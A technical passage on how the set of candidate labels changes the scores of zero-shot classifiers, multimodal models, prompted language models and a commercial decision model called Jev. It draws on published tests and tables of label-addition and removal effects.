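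The model and its training data also affect how often such errors occur. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) ran a similar test on two sizes of CLIP and four versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on public data. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of FairFace portraits received a crime-related label, and at most 1% received a non-human one. They did not test adding "child", but they tried a method that removes race and gender from the caption vectors and leaves the image network unchanged. In the smaller CLIP model, this method nearly eliminated the gap between men and women in crime-related labels, but it raised the share of all portraits with such a label from 8% to 28%.

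### A close wrong description

OpenAI's researchers also tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, taken from 12 video sequences of outdoor scenes. They wrote captions for the scenes by hand and gave CLIP at least six to choose from for each image. It chose the right one for 91.8% of the images. They then added at least one caption that was wrong but close to the right one, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close caption for 40.7% of the images.

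These figures add up to the original 91.8%. As with "child", an image could only keep its original caption or move to an added one, so the whole loss consists of images that CLIP had previously classified correctly. CLIP encoded each image the same way in both tests, but the easier list did not test whether it could tell a white car from a red one.

Even with only two options to choose from, CLIP scored close to chance when the researchers tested whether it could detect a small detail, such as a person standing in the corner. Longer lists tend to lower accuracy, but not steadily. In a test on celebrity photos, the best CLIP model named 59.2% correctly from 100 possible names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000.

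The length of the list affects thresholds more directly. The researchers labeled photos of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations, keeping every label that scored above a threshold. At 4%, the highest-scoring labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The average score across 300 labels is 0.33%, so a 4% threshold is 12 times the average. With 20 labels, the average is 5%, and the same threshold would admit labels that scored below average.

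The person who writes the label list therefore helps determine how the system classifies images, even without changing the model. Omitting "child" from a list that contains "thief", for example, affects how many children the system labels as thieves. OpenAI advised against using CLIP even for image search in a constrained setting without thorough testing on a "specific, fixed class taxonomy", which means testing the list together with the model. A developer who later adds or removes a label has a different classifier, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

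### Random and confusable options

The same problem affects tests of multimodal language models, newer systems that accept images as well as text and answer in words. Unlike CLIP, they read the whole list of labels in their prompt. Researchers often test them with multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options, called distractors, can be easy or hard to rule out.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much this matters. They used 625 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. For each photo, they offered each model the official label and three distractors, which were random categories, categories with similar names, or categories that another image classifier often confused with the official one. In a further test, they put all 1,000 categories in the prompt.

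| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | Often confused | All 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

Kisel and colleagues report that replacing random distractors with confusable ones lowers scores by 10 to 15 points, and in the four models the drop ranges from 9 to 19. Random distractors also hide differences between models. GPT-4o and LLaVA-OneVision score about equally well in the first column but are 32 points apart in the last. These models are no longer the newest, but we would also learn little about better models from a test on which all four score above 99%.

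Categories with similar names make weaker distractors than categories that look alike. For "lens cap", the nearest names were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell from a lens cap in a photo. An earlier study that chose distractors by name found a drop of only 2.3 points for an older Qwen model.

Another cause of the drop in the last column is that the models, given 1,000 categories in the prompt, sometimes gave an answer that was not on the list, which counted as wrong. On a larger set of 31,250 photos, this happened for 0.9% of photos with InternVL3.5, 5.3% with GPT-4o and 26.8% with LLaVA-OneVision. Matching each of these answers to the nearest category name raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%, but GPT-4o's by only one point.

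### When the right label is missing

Some of those stray answers were reasonable. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the 31,250 photos, and 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet category. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 16.4% of these photos, about three times its usual rate. In one photo it identified a seagull. ImageNet has no label for seagulls, so a person or model limited to its list has to choose something else. The official label was "breakwater", and the annotators had settled on "albatross" and "mountain".

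For 55 of the 625 photos in the multiple-choice test, the annotators had rejected the official label. With random distractors, the test still offered that label as the right answer, alongside three others that the annotators had not chosen either. GPT-4o scored 99.6% on this test, so it disagreed with the official labels on only two or three photos. More than 50 of the answers counted as correct were therefore labels that the annotators had rejected.

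GPT-4o could not choose the annotators' label while it was missing from the options. Once it was added, GPT-4o chose it 52% of the time for the 36 of these photos with exactly one label from the annotators. Those labels weren't always right, since the annotators overturned about half of their own single-label corrections in a second review of cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with them.

### SigLIP and separate scores

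CLIP's training applies a softmax to the captions in each batch, so a logit of zero has no fixed meaning. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced SigLIP, which instead treats each image-text pair as a separate yes/no question. They describe this as moving from "pick the right class" to "rate this pair".

SigLIP computes a logit as *t* × similarity + *b*, where *t* and *b* are learned in training, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability that the image and text belong together. In a batch of about 16,000 images, each image has one matching text and roughly 16,000 that count as mismatches. Zhai and colleagues therefore started *b* at −10, so that a pair with a similarity of zero gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the actual frequency of matches.

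If a SigLIP model scored "thief" for a portrait with the sigmoid, adding "child" would not change that score. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax to the logits of all the candidate labels, which makes each score depend on the other labels. The softmax also discards what the model learned about the zero point, because *b* is the same for every label and cancels out.

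SigLIP is trained to predict whether a text is the one that came with an image, so even with the sigmoid, its score is not the probability that a label is true. The method assumes that every other text in the batch is a mismatch, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. For example, "a photo of a dog" may be true of thousands of images in the training data but be the actual caption of very few.

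The scores also depend on the ratio of mismatched to matched pairs in training. When Zhai and colleagues cut the mismatched pairs from 16,000 per match to 1.6, *b* and the logits generally rose. For an ideal model, removing mismatches at random on this scale would multiply the odds of a match by 10,000 and add 9.2 nats to every logit. The score of a pair with a logit of −5 would rise from 0.007 to 0.985, crossing a threshold of 0.5 with the same picture and label.

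Their benchmarks could not detect such a shift, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the ranking unchanged. SigLIP does well on rankings, and in tests by Kisel and colleagues its successor, SigLIP 2, chose the official label from all 1,000 categories for 84.1% of photos, compared with 76.4% for GPT-4o.

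## Language models prompted with a list: removing an answer option

General language models, such as those behind chatbots, can also work as classifiers when the user lists the candidate labels in the prompt and asks the model to pick one. Unlike CLIP and entailment classifiers, a language model processes the whole list before it scores any label, so removing one label can change the logits of all the others.

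### Three ways to read an answer

A language model gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of quick decisions by AI models, uses these probabilities for classification. Each prompt contains an input, a question, a list of lettered options and an instruction to reply with a letter only. One question asks which date comes 80 days after 18 March 1968 and offers four dates. The researchers read the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" where the answer would begin, then divide each by the sum of the four to get normalised scores.

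A program can also score the full text of each label, instead of a letter, as a continuation of the prompt. A label's probability is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a standard correction, which divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. This correction doesn't always help. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), correcting for length raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 0.16 to 0.36 on a Yahoo dataset but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.18 on news articles.

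The third method lets the model write its answer and matches the text to a label. This gives a choice but no score, and the choice may not be the letter that had the highest probability. *My Answer is C* (2024) found such mismatches in models trained to follow instructions. One sample answer in the paper opens with "As a female, college-educated individual" and names option A only later, so the answer's first token isn't a choice.

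### How each label reaches every logit

Researchers used to give the model the question and one candidate answer at a time, a method called cloze prompting. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argued for listing all the options instead, and found that this made answers much more accurate in models that are good at linking letters to options. But normalised scores, which have to follow Luce's rule under cloze prompting, no longer have to when the options are listed.

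When the prompt lists the options, the model computes the logit for "A" from everything that precedes the answer, including options B, C and D. Because the letter "A" has no inherent meaning, the model has to work out which option is best and then find the letter next to it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) distinguishes these two steps. When a guard model's prompt lists safety policies, its output also depends on the whole list.

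### A survey question about family

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, politics and work. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), compares the survey's results with the probabilities that language models give to the same answers. One question asks how important family is in the respondent's life, with answers ranging from "very important" to "not at all important". Johnson reports that removing "not at all important" changed the relative probabilities of the remaining answers, even though that option had received very little probability.

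Johnson gives figures for only two of the four answers. The other two share the remaining 9%, which the table splits into 8% and 1% for illustration.

| Answer | All four offered | Three offered, by renormalising | Three offered, Johnson's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| very important | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| rather important | 8% (assumed) | 8% | 10% |
| not very important | 7% | 7% | 15% |
| not at all important | 1% (assumed) | – | – |

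Renormalising can only raise the remaining scores. Even if the removed answer had held the whole 9%, "very important" would have risen only to 92% and "not very important" to 8%. Instead, "very important" fell by nine points and "not very important" more than doubled. The ratio between them dropped from 12 to 5, a shift of 0.88 nats.

Removing "not at all" makes "not very important" the lowest answer on the scale, so it might reasonably gain the removed answer's share, but no more than that. "Very important" would then stay at 84%. Tversky's elimination by aspects can't explain the fall in "very important" either, because under that theory, as under Luce's rule, removing an option never lowers the probability of another.

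These figures are probably at least partly illustrative. Johnson writes that the model "might assign" 84% and that the score "might drop" to 75%, without naming a model or showing a table of results. Elsewhere, the thesis gives 84% as the score for "very important" from PaLM-62b, a Google model from 2022, but it does not report the other three figures as measurements.

The thesis's description of the method also makes the figures hard to explain. Johnson submitted each question with one answer at a time and normalised the results. If the prompt did not also list the other answers, removing one could not have changed the ratios between the remaining scores. Johnson then averaged the normalised scores over several wordings of the question, which can change the ratios slightly, but "very important" would still have risen in every wording and so in the average. Johnson's general claim that models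 repeatedly violated IIA may well be right, but the 0.88 nats should not count as a measurement. Google has since retired the models, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. Seven were open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, so the researchers could read their logits directly. The other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All 12 answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

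To test IIA, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. No sensible investor would choose it, so it should not affect the choice between A and B. If *D* is the change in the log-odds of A against B, their index is

2 / (1 + *e*^|*D*|).

The index is 1 if the log-odds stay the same. It falls to 0.5 if they shift by 1.1 nats, which triples the odds or cuts them to a third. Average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, with a median of 0.54. A shift of about one nat on every menu would give this median. Rajput and colleagues found a shift of similar size in a prompted Qwen model.

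Buchanan and Foster also tested five other axioms, and the models did well on four of them. For example, the models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were rarely circular. The fifth axiom, reflexivity, requires that two identical portfolios get equal probabilities. Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six axioms, but in the published results, 11 of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity. Several gave nearly all the probability to one letter when both options were the same.

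Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two failures have a common cause, because a model that is sensitive to an option's position also changes its odds when the list grows. To remove simple position effects from the IIA test, they presented the portfolios in different orders. Suppose the logit of "A" is 1.5 higher than that of "B" at first, but 0.5 lower than that of "B" after the two portfolios swap places. Half the difference between 1.5 and −0.5 is 1.0, which is the model's preference for the portfolio originally listed first. The remaining 0.5 is a bonus for being listed first. A constant bonus cancels out across the two orders, so it can't explain the shifts that remain.

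The two indices are also only weakly correlated, at about 0.24 across the 12 models. In the seven open-weight models, IIA is much more closely related to the strength of a model's preferences. The table measures this strength by how far the logits move when one portfolio improves by a fixed amount.

| Open-weight model | Strength of preferences | IIA index | Equivalent shift (nats) | Reflexivity index |
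|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.65 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.12 | 2.73 | 0.00 |

This would make sense if a third option weakened every preference by a similar proportion. A 25% reduction would lower a preference of 4 nats by 1 nat, but a preference of 0.4 nats by only 0.1. The researchers' training experiment also supports this explanation. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly strong preferences, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, and the IIA index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. The closed models fit this explanation less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had strong preferences but still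 scored 0.80.

A large shift in nats does not always matter in practice. If a model scores A 7 nats above the alternative and the gap shrinks to 4.3, the probability of A falls only from 0.999 to 0.987. Buchanan and Foster note that a model's order of preference was fairly stable, with instability visible only when two options were nearly equal. If a threshold triggers an alarm or a block, the decisions at risk of changing are therefore those for cases whose scores are already close to it.

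### An earlier test with rankings

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had already found that removing an option can change the order of the others. They asked five models to rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions from 57 subjects, then removed one answer and asked again. A similarity score of 100 means the remaining three stayed in the same order, as Luce's rule requires.

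Removing a wrong answer gave similarities from about 65 for Llama 3 70B to 81 for GPT-4o. Removing the correct answer lowered the range to between 50 and 66. This larger effect may partly arise because the model then has to rank three wrong answers and may have little basis for ranking one above another. When a wrong answer is removed, the correct one can stay at the top, leaving only two wrong ones that can change places.

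Some of the instability is not caused by removing an answer. Changing only the markers, from letters to Arabic or Roman numerals, gave similarities of 87 to 93 on the full lists. These scores are not strictly comparable with those from removing an answer, because one swap counts for more in a list of three than in a list of four, but the gap suggests that removal has an effect of its own.

### Order and letters

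Removing an option from the middle of a list moves the later ones up and usually gives them new letters. Both changes can affect the scores. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that models tend to favour certain letters whatever the options are and, less regularly, certain positions in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided option D. This could be a bias against the letter or against the last position, and finding out which would require varying letters and positions separately.

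Removing the last option from a list leaves the other options' letters and positions unchanged, but it makes a different option last. A better removal test runs the full and shortened lists in every possible order and averages the log-odds of the labels under study. With four options, this takes 24 runs for the full list and six for the shortened one.

### The wording of the labels

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) varied the wording and order of labels separately in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*. They asked models whether a text supports or opposes a claim, kept the rest of the prompt fixed, and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "agree" for "support". In the three models they studied most closely, the best wording scored more than 0.1 higher in F1 than the worst on all nine datasets. Llama 3.1's F1 on one dataset ranged from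 0.38 to 0.91. Changing the order made little difference on average, but it could lower F1 by more than 0.2 even with well-chosen labels.

Single letters can carry meaning too. In *SALSA* (2025), a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and it did worst when "N" stood for yes and "Y" for no. An experiment that removes a label should therefore keep the text and marker of every remaining label the same. It should also avoid labels such as "other", whose meaning depends on which other labels are listed.

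### Synonyms that are not on the list

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with scoring the text of each label. Different strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability even if only one of them is on the list. Suppose the question is what someone is typing on, and the options are "computer" and "typewriter". A model might give "computer" 0.25, "PC" 0.25 and "typewriter" 0.30. The two words for a computer total 0.50, but "PC" is not an option, so "typewriter" wins with a normalised score of about 0.55.

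This differs from adding a clone to the list, because "PC" receives a share of the probability without being an option. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for it by dividing each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for the same kind of task without the particular question. This improved results for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition can't change the answer if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading labels. In the typewriter example, unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, so the competition can change the answer.

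Prompts that list options by letter largely avoid competition from unlisted strings. In ten of the 12 models Buchanan and Foster tested, the offered letters received more than 96% of the probability. For the open-weight models, the researchers added the probabilities of variants of the same letter, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Experimenters can check for competition by reporting the offered letters' total probability for every list, since a change would show that unlisted strings had gained or lost probability.

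### Fewer labels for Bangla hate speech

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested language models on 5,000 social media comments in Bangla, half of which were not hateful. The six labels were "Sexual Harassment", "Offensive", "Violence", "Harmful", "Propaganda" and "Not Hateful". The researchers chose labels with overlapping meanings to see whether the models would confuse them.

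Hasan and colleagues then cut the list step by step from six labels to two, using the smallest model from each family. F1 rose in every family, and removing "Offensive" helped most. They conclude that labels with similar meanings confuse the models. That is plausible for "Offensive", which also describes most threats and harassment, so a model that applies it to a violent threat gives a reasonable answer that the dataset counts as wrong.

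However, F1 would probably have risen even if the list had no effect on how the models processed a comment. A random guess is right one time in six with six labels and half the time with two. A shorter list can also remove the chance of choosing the wrong hateful label. Suppose half the comments are hateful, and a model distinguishes hateful comments from harmless ones 80% of the time but picks at random among five hateful labels. It labels 80% of the harmless comments correctly but only 16% of the hateful ones, or 48% overall. If the only labels are "hateful" and "not hateful", the same model is right 80% of the time.

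To separate the two effects, researchers could use only comments whose correct label is on both lists. They would first run the model with all six labels, delete the score for "Offensive" and pick the highest of the remaining five. Then they would run it again without "Offensive" in the prompt. Any improvement in the first step would come from having one fewer wrong label to choose, because the other scores stay the same. Only a further difference in the second step would show that the word "Offensive" in the prompt had changed how the model scored the other labels.

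## A pre-registered test of one added label in a commercial decision model

A decision model is a classifier built for use inside other software. It takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. A support desk, for example, can forward each message to the department with the highest probability. TypeSafe AI released the decision model Jev on 15 September 2026, and competitors soon followed. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes one from Microsoft, and *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports tests of two more, from Liquid AI and OpenAI.

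Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, trace most parts of the design to older methods, including entailment classifiers. But TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell from its design whether the list of options affects how Jev scores each one. Rajput and colleagues measured this with 299,463 calls to the model.

### Choice and Noul questions

AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) lists three kinds of question that developers can ask Jev about a text. A Choice question offers up to 255 named options and returns normalised scores, which are probabilities that add up to one. A Noul question returns the probability that a single statement is true, which makes it a per-label score. A Score question rates the text against a rubric. One call can contain many questions about the same text.

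The probabilities are a large part of the appeal. With an ordinary language model, researchers have to calculate them from token probabilities, which some providers do not release (*JEV versus LLMs*, 2026).

TypeSafe trains Jev with calibration as an explicit goal. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's Choice probabilities well calibrated overall, although the average top score was higher than the accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. A well-calibrated model's scores can still depend on which labels are offered, because calibration is an average over many texts. If a new label raises the score of "threat" for some messages and lowers it for others, the average may hardly change.

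### A confidence value that depends on the number of options

Along with the probabilities, Jev returns a "confidence" value for each Choice question. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, give the documented formula, in which max *p* is the highest probability and *K* the number of options:

confidence = (max *p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

The top probability can't be lower than 1/*K*, its value when all options are equally likely. The formula rescales the range from 1/*K* to 1 to run from 0 to 1. The same top probability therefore gives a different confidence when the number of options changes.

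| Number of options | Confidence if the top probability is 0.60 | Top probability needed for a confidence of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 255 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Suppose the forum from the earlier examples sends a message to a human moderator whenever the confidence is below 0.30. A message that scores 0.60 for "threat" and 0.40 for "neutral" has a confidence of 0.20, so a moderator sees it. The forum then adds the label "recipe", which scores zero for this message. The other probabilities stay the same, but the confidence doubles to 0.40 and the message no longer reaches a moderator.

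The effect is opposite to that of softmax, in which an extra label can only lower the other scores. It also affects comparisons between tasks with different numbers of labels. He and colleagues used four labels for one set of patient records and three for two others, so a top probability of 0.60 would give a confidence of 0.47 on the first set and 0.40 on the others. They based their calibration checks on the probabilities instead. Developers who set a threshold on the top probability avoid this problem, but they still depend on the probabilities being stable.

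### How the test worked

Rajput and colleagues pre-registered their study, fixing their hypotheses, texts, labels and analysis code before the first measured call. They used 2,500 texts from three public datasets. BANKING77 and CLINC150 each supplied 1,000 short customer requests, which people had sorted by intent (what the customer wants). BANKING77 has 77 intents, all about banking, and CLINC150 has 150. The other 500 texts were news articles from AG News, which has four topics and served as a control.

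In a preliminary run with the full list of labels, the researchers picked out two labels for each text: the right one and the wrong one with the highest average score, here called the rival. They then offered Jev only these two, and afterwards these two plus a third. The third label was one of five kinds:

- an unrelated label from another dataset, such as a news topic among banking intents
- a random label from the same dataset
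- the label most similar in meaning to the right one
- the label most similar in meaning to the rival
- a paraphrase of the rival

The outcome was how much the new label changed the log-odds of the right label against the rival. This change is zero if the new label only enlarges the softmax total. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and sometimes returns zero, which has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.005 to each probability before taking the ratio. They also varied the order of the labels and averaged the results, so that a bonus for being listed first would cancel out.

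The rival scored close to zero on most texts, which makes the ratio hard to measure. The researchers therefore measured shifts only on contested texts, those where the right label and the rival had each scored at least 0.05 in the preliminary run. There were 647 of these, about a quarter of the total.

### Correcting for run-to-run noise

Two identical calls to Jev typically return slightly different probabilities. This noise makes shifts look larger than they are, because a random change of 0.1 nats in either direction counts as a shift of 0.1. The researchers ran each list twice and used the differences between the repeats to remove the noise. For each text they calculated

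*y* = *D*² − (*n*₃² + *n*₂²) / 2

where *D* is the measured shift in log-odds, *n*₃ is the difference between the two runs with three labels, and *n*₂ is the difference between the two runs with two labels.

The measured shift *D* contains the noise of one three-label result and one two-label result. Each repeat difference contains the noise of its own list twice, so its expected square is twice what that list's noise adds to *D*². The amount to subtract is therefore half the sum of the two squared repeat differences. For example, a measured shift of 0.30 with repeat differences of 0.20 and 0.10 gives *y* = 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065. The researchers averaged *y* over all texts and took the square root to get the typical size of the systematic shift. On simulated data with no real shift, *y* averaged zero, while a simpler subtraction of the noise gave shifts that were too large.

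### Results for one added label

In both main datasets, all five kinds of label moved the log-odds by more than noise could explain. The table gives the typical systematic shift in nats and the average shift, which is positive when it favours the correct label. The averages combine BANKING77 and CLINC150, with the new label listed last.

| Added label | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | AG News | Average shift | Probability taken (BANKING77) |
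|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, same dataset | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

For comparison, the run-to-run noise in the two main datasets was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. An unrelated label took about 0.1% of the probability, so under Luce's rule, adding it would have multiplied the other scores by 0.999 and left their ratio unchanged. Instead, the typical shift was 0.20 nats, which changed the ratio by a factor of about 1.2.

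The typical shifts are much larger than the average shifts because the log-odds rose for some texts and fell for others. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score therefore cannot correct for an added label.

Adding a label similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, which raised the odds of the right label by about 10%. Tversky's elimination by aspects predicts a shift in this direction. Jev showed no sign of the opposite pattern, the attraction effect, which studies of shoppers have also found. In that effect, an inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular.

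However, Tversky's theory also implies that a label similar to the right answer should take probability from it, and in this test the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers listed the similar label first, the right answer gained 0.10 nats. Similarity therefore explains only part of the pattern. The small average gains from unrelated and random labels occurred only where the right answer was already ahead, so extra labels may slightly strengthen whatever preference Jev already has.

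Listing the new label first also increased the other effects of similar labels. The average shift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats for a label similar to the rival, and from 0.36 to 0.57 for a paraphrase. To test whether the label names themselves caused the shifts, the researchers replaced them with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original text into the options' descriptions. The shifts were at least as large as before.

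### A paraphrase of the rival

The paraphrase works as a clone test, as described in the first section. The next table shows average probabilities for 547 contested texts, after the researchers excluded paraphrases closer in meaning to the right label than to the rival.

| | Right label | Rival | Paraphrase | Rival and paraphrase together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.34 | – | 0.34 |
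| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Tversky's prediction | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The right label kept almost all its probability, as Tversky's theory predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the rival, whereas an exact substitute would have received half. In log-odds, the right label gained 0.37 nats on the rival, about halfway between Luce's prediction of zero and Tversky's of 0.69. Against the rival and the paraphrase together, the right label lost 0.11 nats, where Luce's rule predicts a loss of 0.69 and Tversky's theory predicts none. By the rules fixed in advance, the result counts as intermediate.

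The split may be uneven partly because of how the researchers chose the labels. The rival was the wrong label with the highest score, so its exact wording may have suited Jev unusually well. The paraphrase was not chosen by its score, but it still scored higher than the original wording for 25% of the texts. Wording can't be the only cause of uneven splits, since Munot found that Jev gives unequal scores even to identical copies of a correct option.

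On the forum, adding "intimidation" next to "threat" would therefore probably change the score of "neutral" very little, but "threat" could lose much of its score and drop below a threshold. The scores of the two hostile labels would add up to roughly the original score of "threat".

### Lists of up to 255 labels

The researchers also lengthened the list of labels step by step for 1,000 texts, keeping the right label and the rival in the first two places. In one version, all the added labels came from unrelated domains. In the other, they came from the same dataset until it had none left.

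| Number of labels | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, same dataset first | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same dataset first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1 nat at 255 labels, which multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7. Labels from unrelated domains did more damage than labels from the same dataset, although they were easier to rule out. At 255 labels, the unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, but they lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.31 nats on average. A developer who uses the same long list of labels for every task may therefore get unstable scores and lose some accuracy.

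The model may handle very long lists differently from short ones. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe describes a two-stage method for choices with many options, which first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. None of the 28 early papers they reviewed tested how this method affects ranking or calibration. The measured shifts rise smoothly, so they do not show where a second stage might begin.

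Adding questions to the call had no such effect. The researchers asked the two-label Choice question alongside up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions and, in other calls, alongside a question about one of the two labels. The average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.0006 in every case. Jev's scores therefore depend on the options within a question, not on how much other material is in the call, so developers can safely bundle separate questions to save time.

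### What two other models suggest about the mechanism

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two models whose methods they knew. The first, Kev-4B, is an open decision model that scores each option independently and then normalises the scores. The second, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is a general language model. It received all the options in its prompt, and the researchers calculated its scores from the probabilities of the option names. Accuracy in this table covers only contested texts, so it is lower than in the previous table.

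| | Jev | Kev-4B | Prompted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added label (nats) | 0.20–0.52 (main datasets) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Paraphrase: right label against the rival | +0.37 | +0.005 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase: right label against both wordings | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 labels | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 labels, unrelated | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |
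| Accuracy with 255 labels, same dataset first | 67.8% | 59.2% | 51.0% |

Kev-4B nearly follows Luce's rule. Under that rule, an exact clone would have lowered the right label by 0.69 nats relative to both wordings combined. The paraphrases lowered it by 0.56 nats, which is what the rule gives if a paraphrase has about three quarters of the original's strength, since ln(1.75) is 0.56. Imperfect paraphrases may therefore also account for part of the uneven split in Jev. A paraphrase of that strength would take 43% of the shared probability, and in Jev it took 34%.

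If Jev only normalised independent scores, its log-odds would have barely changed, as Kev-4B's did. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the options jointly, so that each option's score depends on the others. This fits the findings that labels given almost no probability still cause shifts and that shifts grow with the length of the list. But the comparison cannot establish the mechanism, because the three models also differ in training and probably in size. In *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a wide range of tasks, Jev was right 78% of the time and Kev-4B 69%.

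An open model makes it easier to see how such a dependence can arise. Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a small decision model that processes the text and all the options in one pass. Its last layers let the internal representations of the options influence one another before the model computes a logit for each. Each time the number of options doubled, the gap between the logits of the right label and a fixed wrong one grew by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version, and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version that Khan and colleagues had trained further. Their version divides its logits by 5 before the softmax, so users would see shifts of 0.16 to 0.41 nats in the scores.

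The released version of Laya also depends on the list in a simpler way. It divides its logits by 1.91 when there are two options, 1.76 for three to five, 1.00 for six to ten, and 0.5 for more than ten. Going from ten options to eleven therefore doubles the log-odds between any two labels, even if their logits stay the same, so a label that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. TypeSafe may or may not use a similar correction in Jev.

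### The case for Choice

Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate Noul question about each label, such as whether a message is about a lost card. This nearly eliminated the scores' dependence on the list of labels. Neither a single added label nor a list of 128 changed the ratio of two yes-probabilities by more than 0.02 nats. Noul would be the obvious choice if Jev's users only needed comparable scores.

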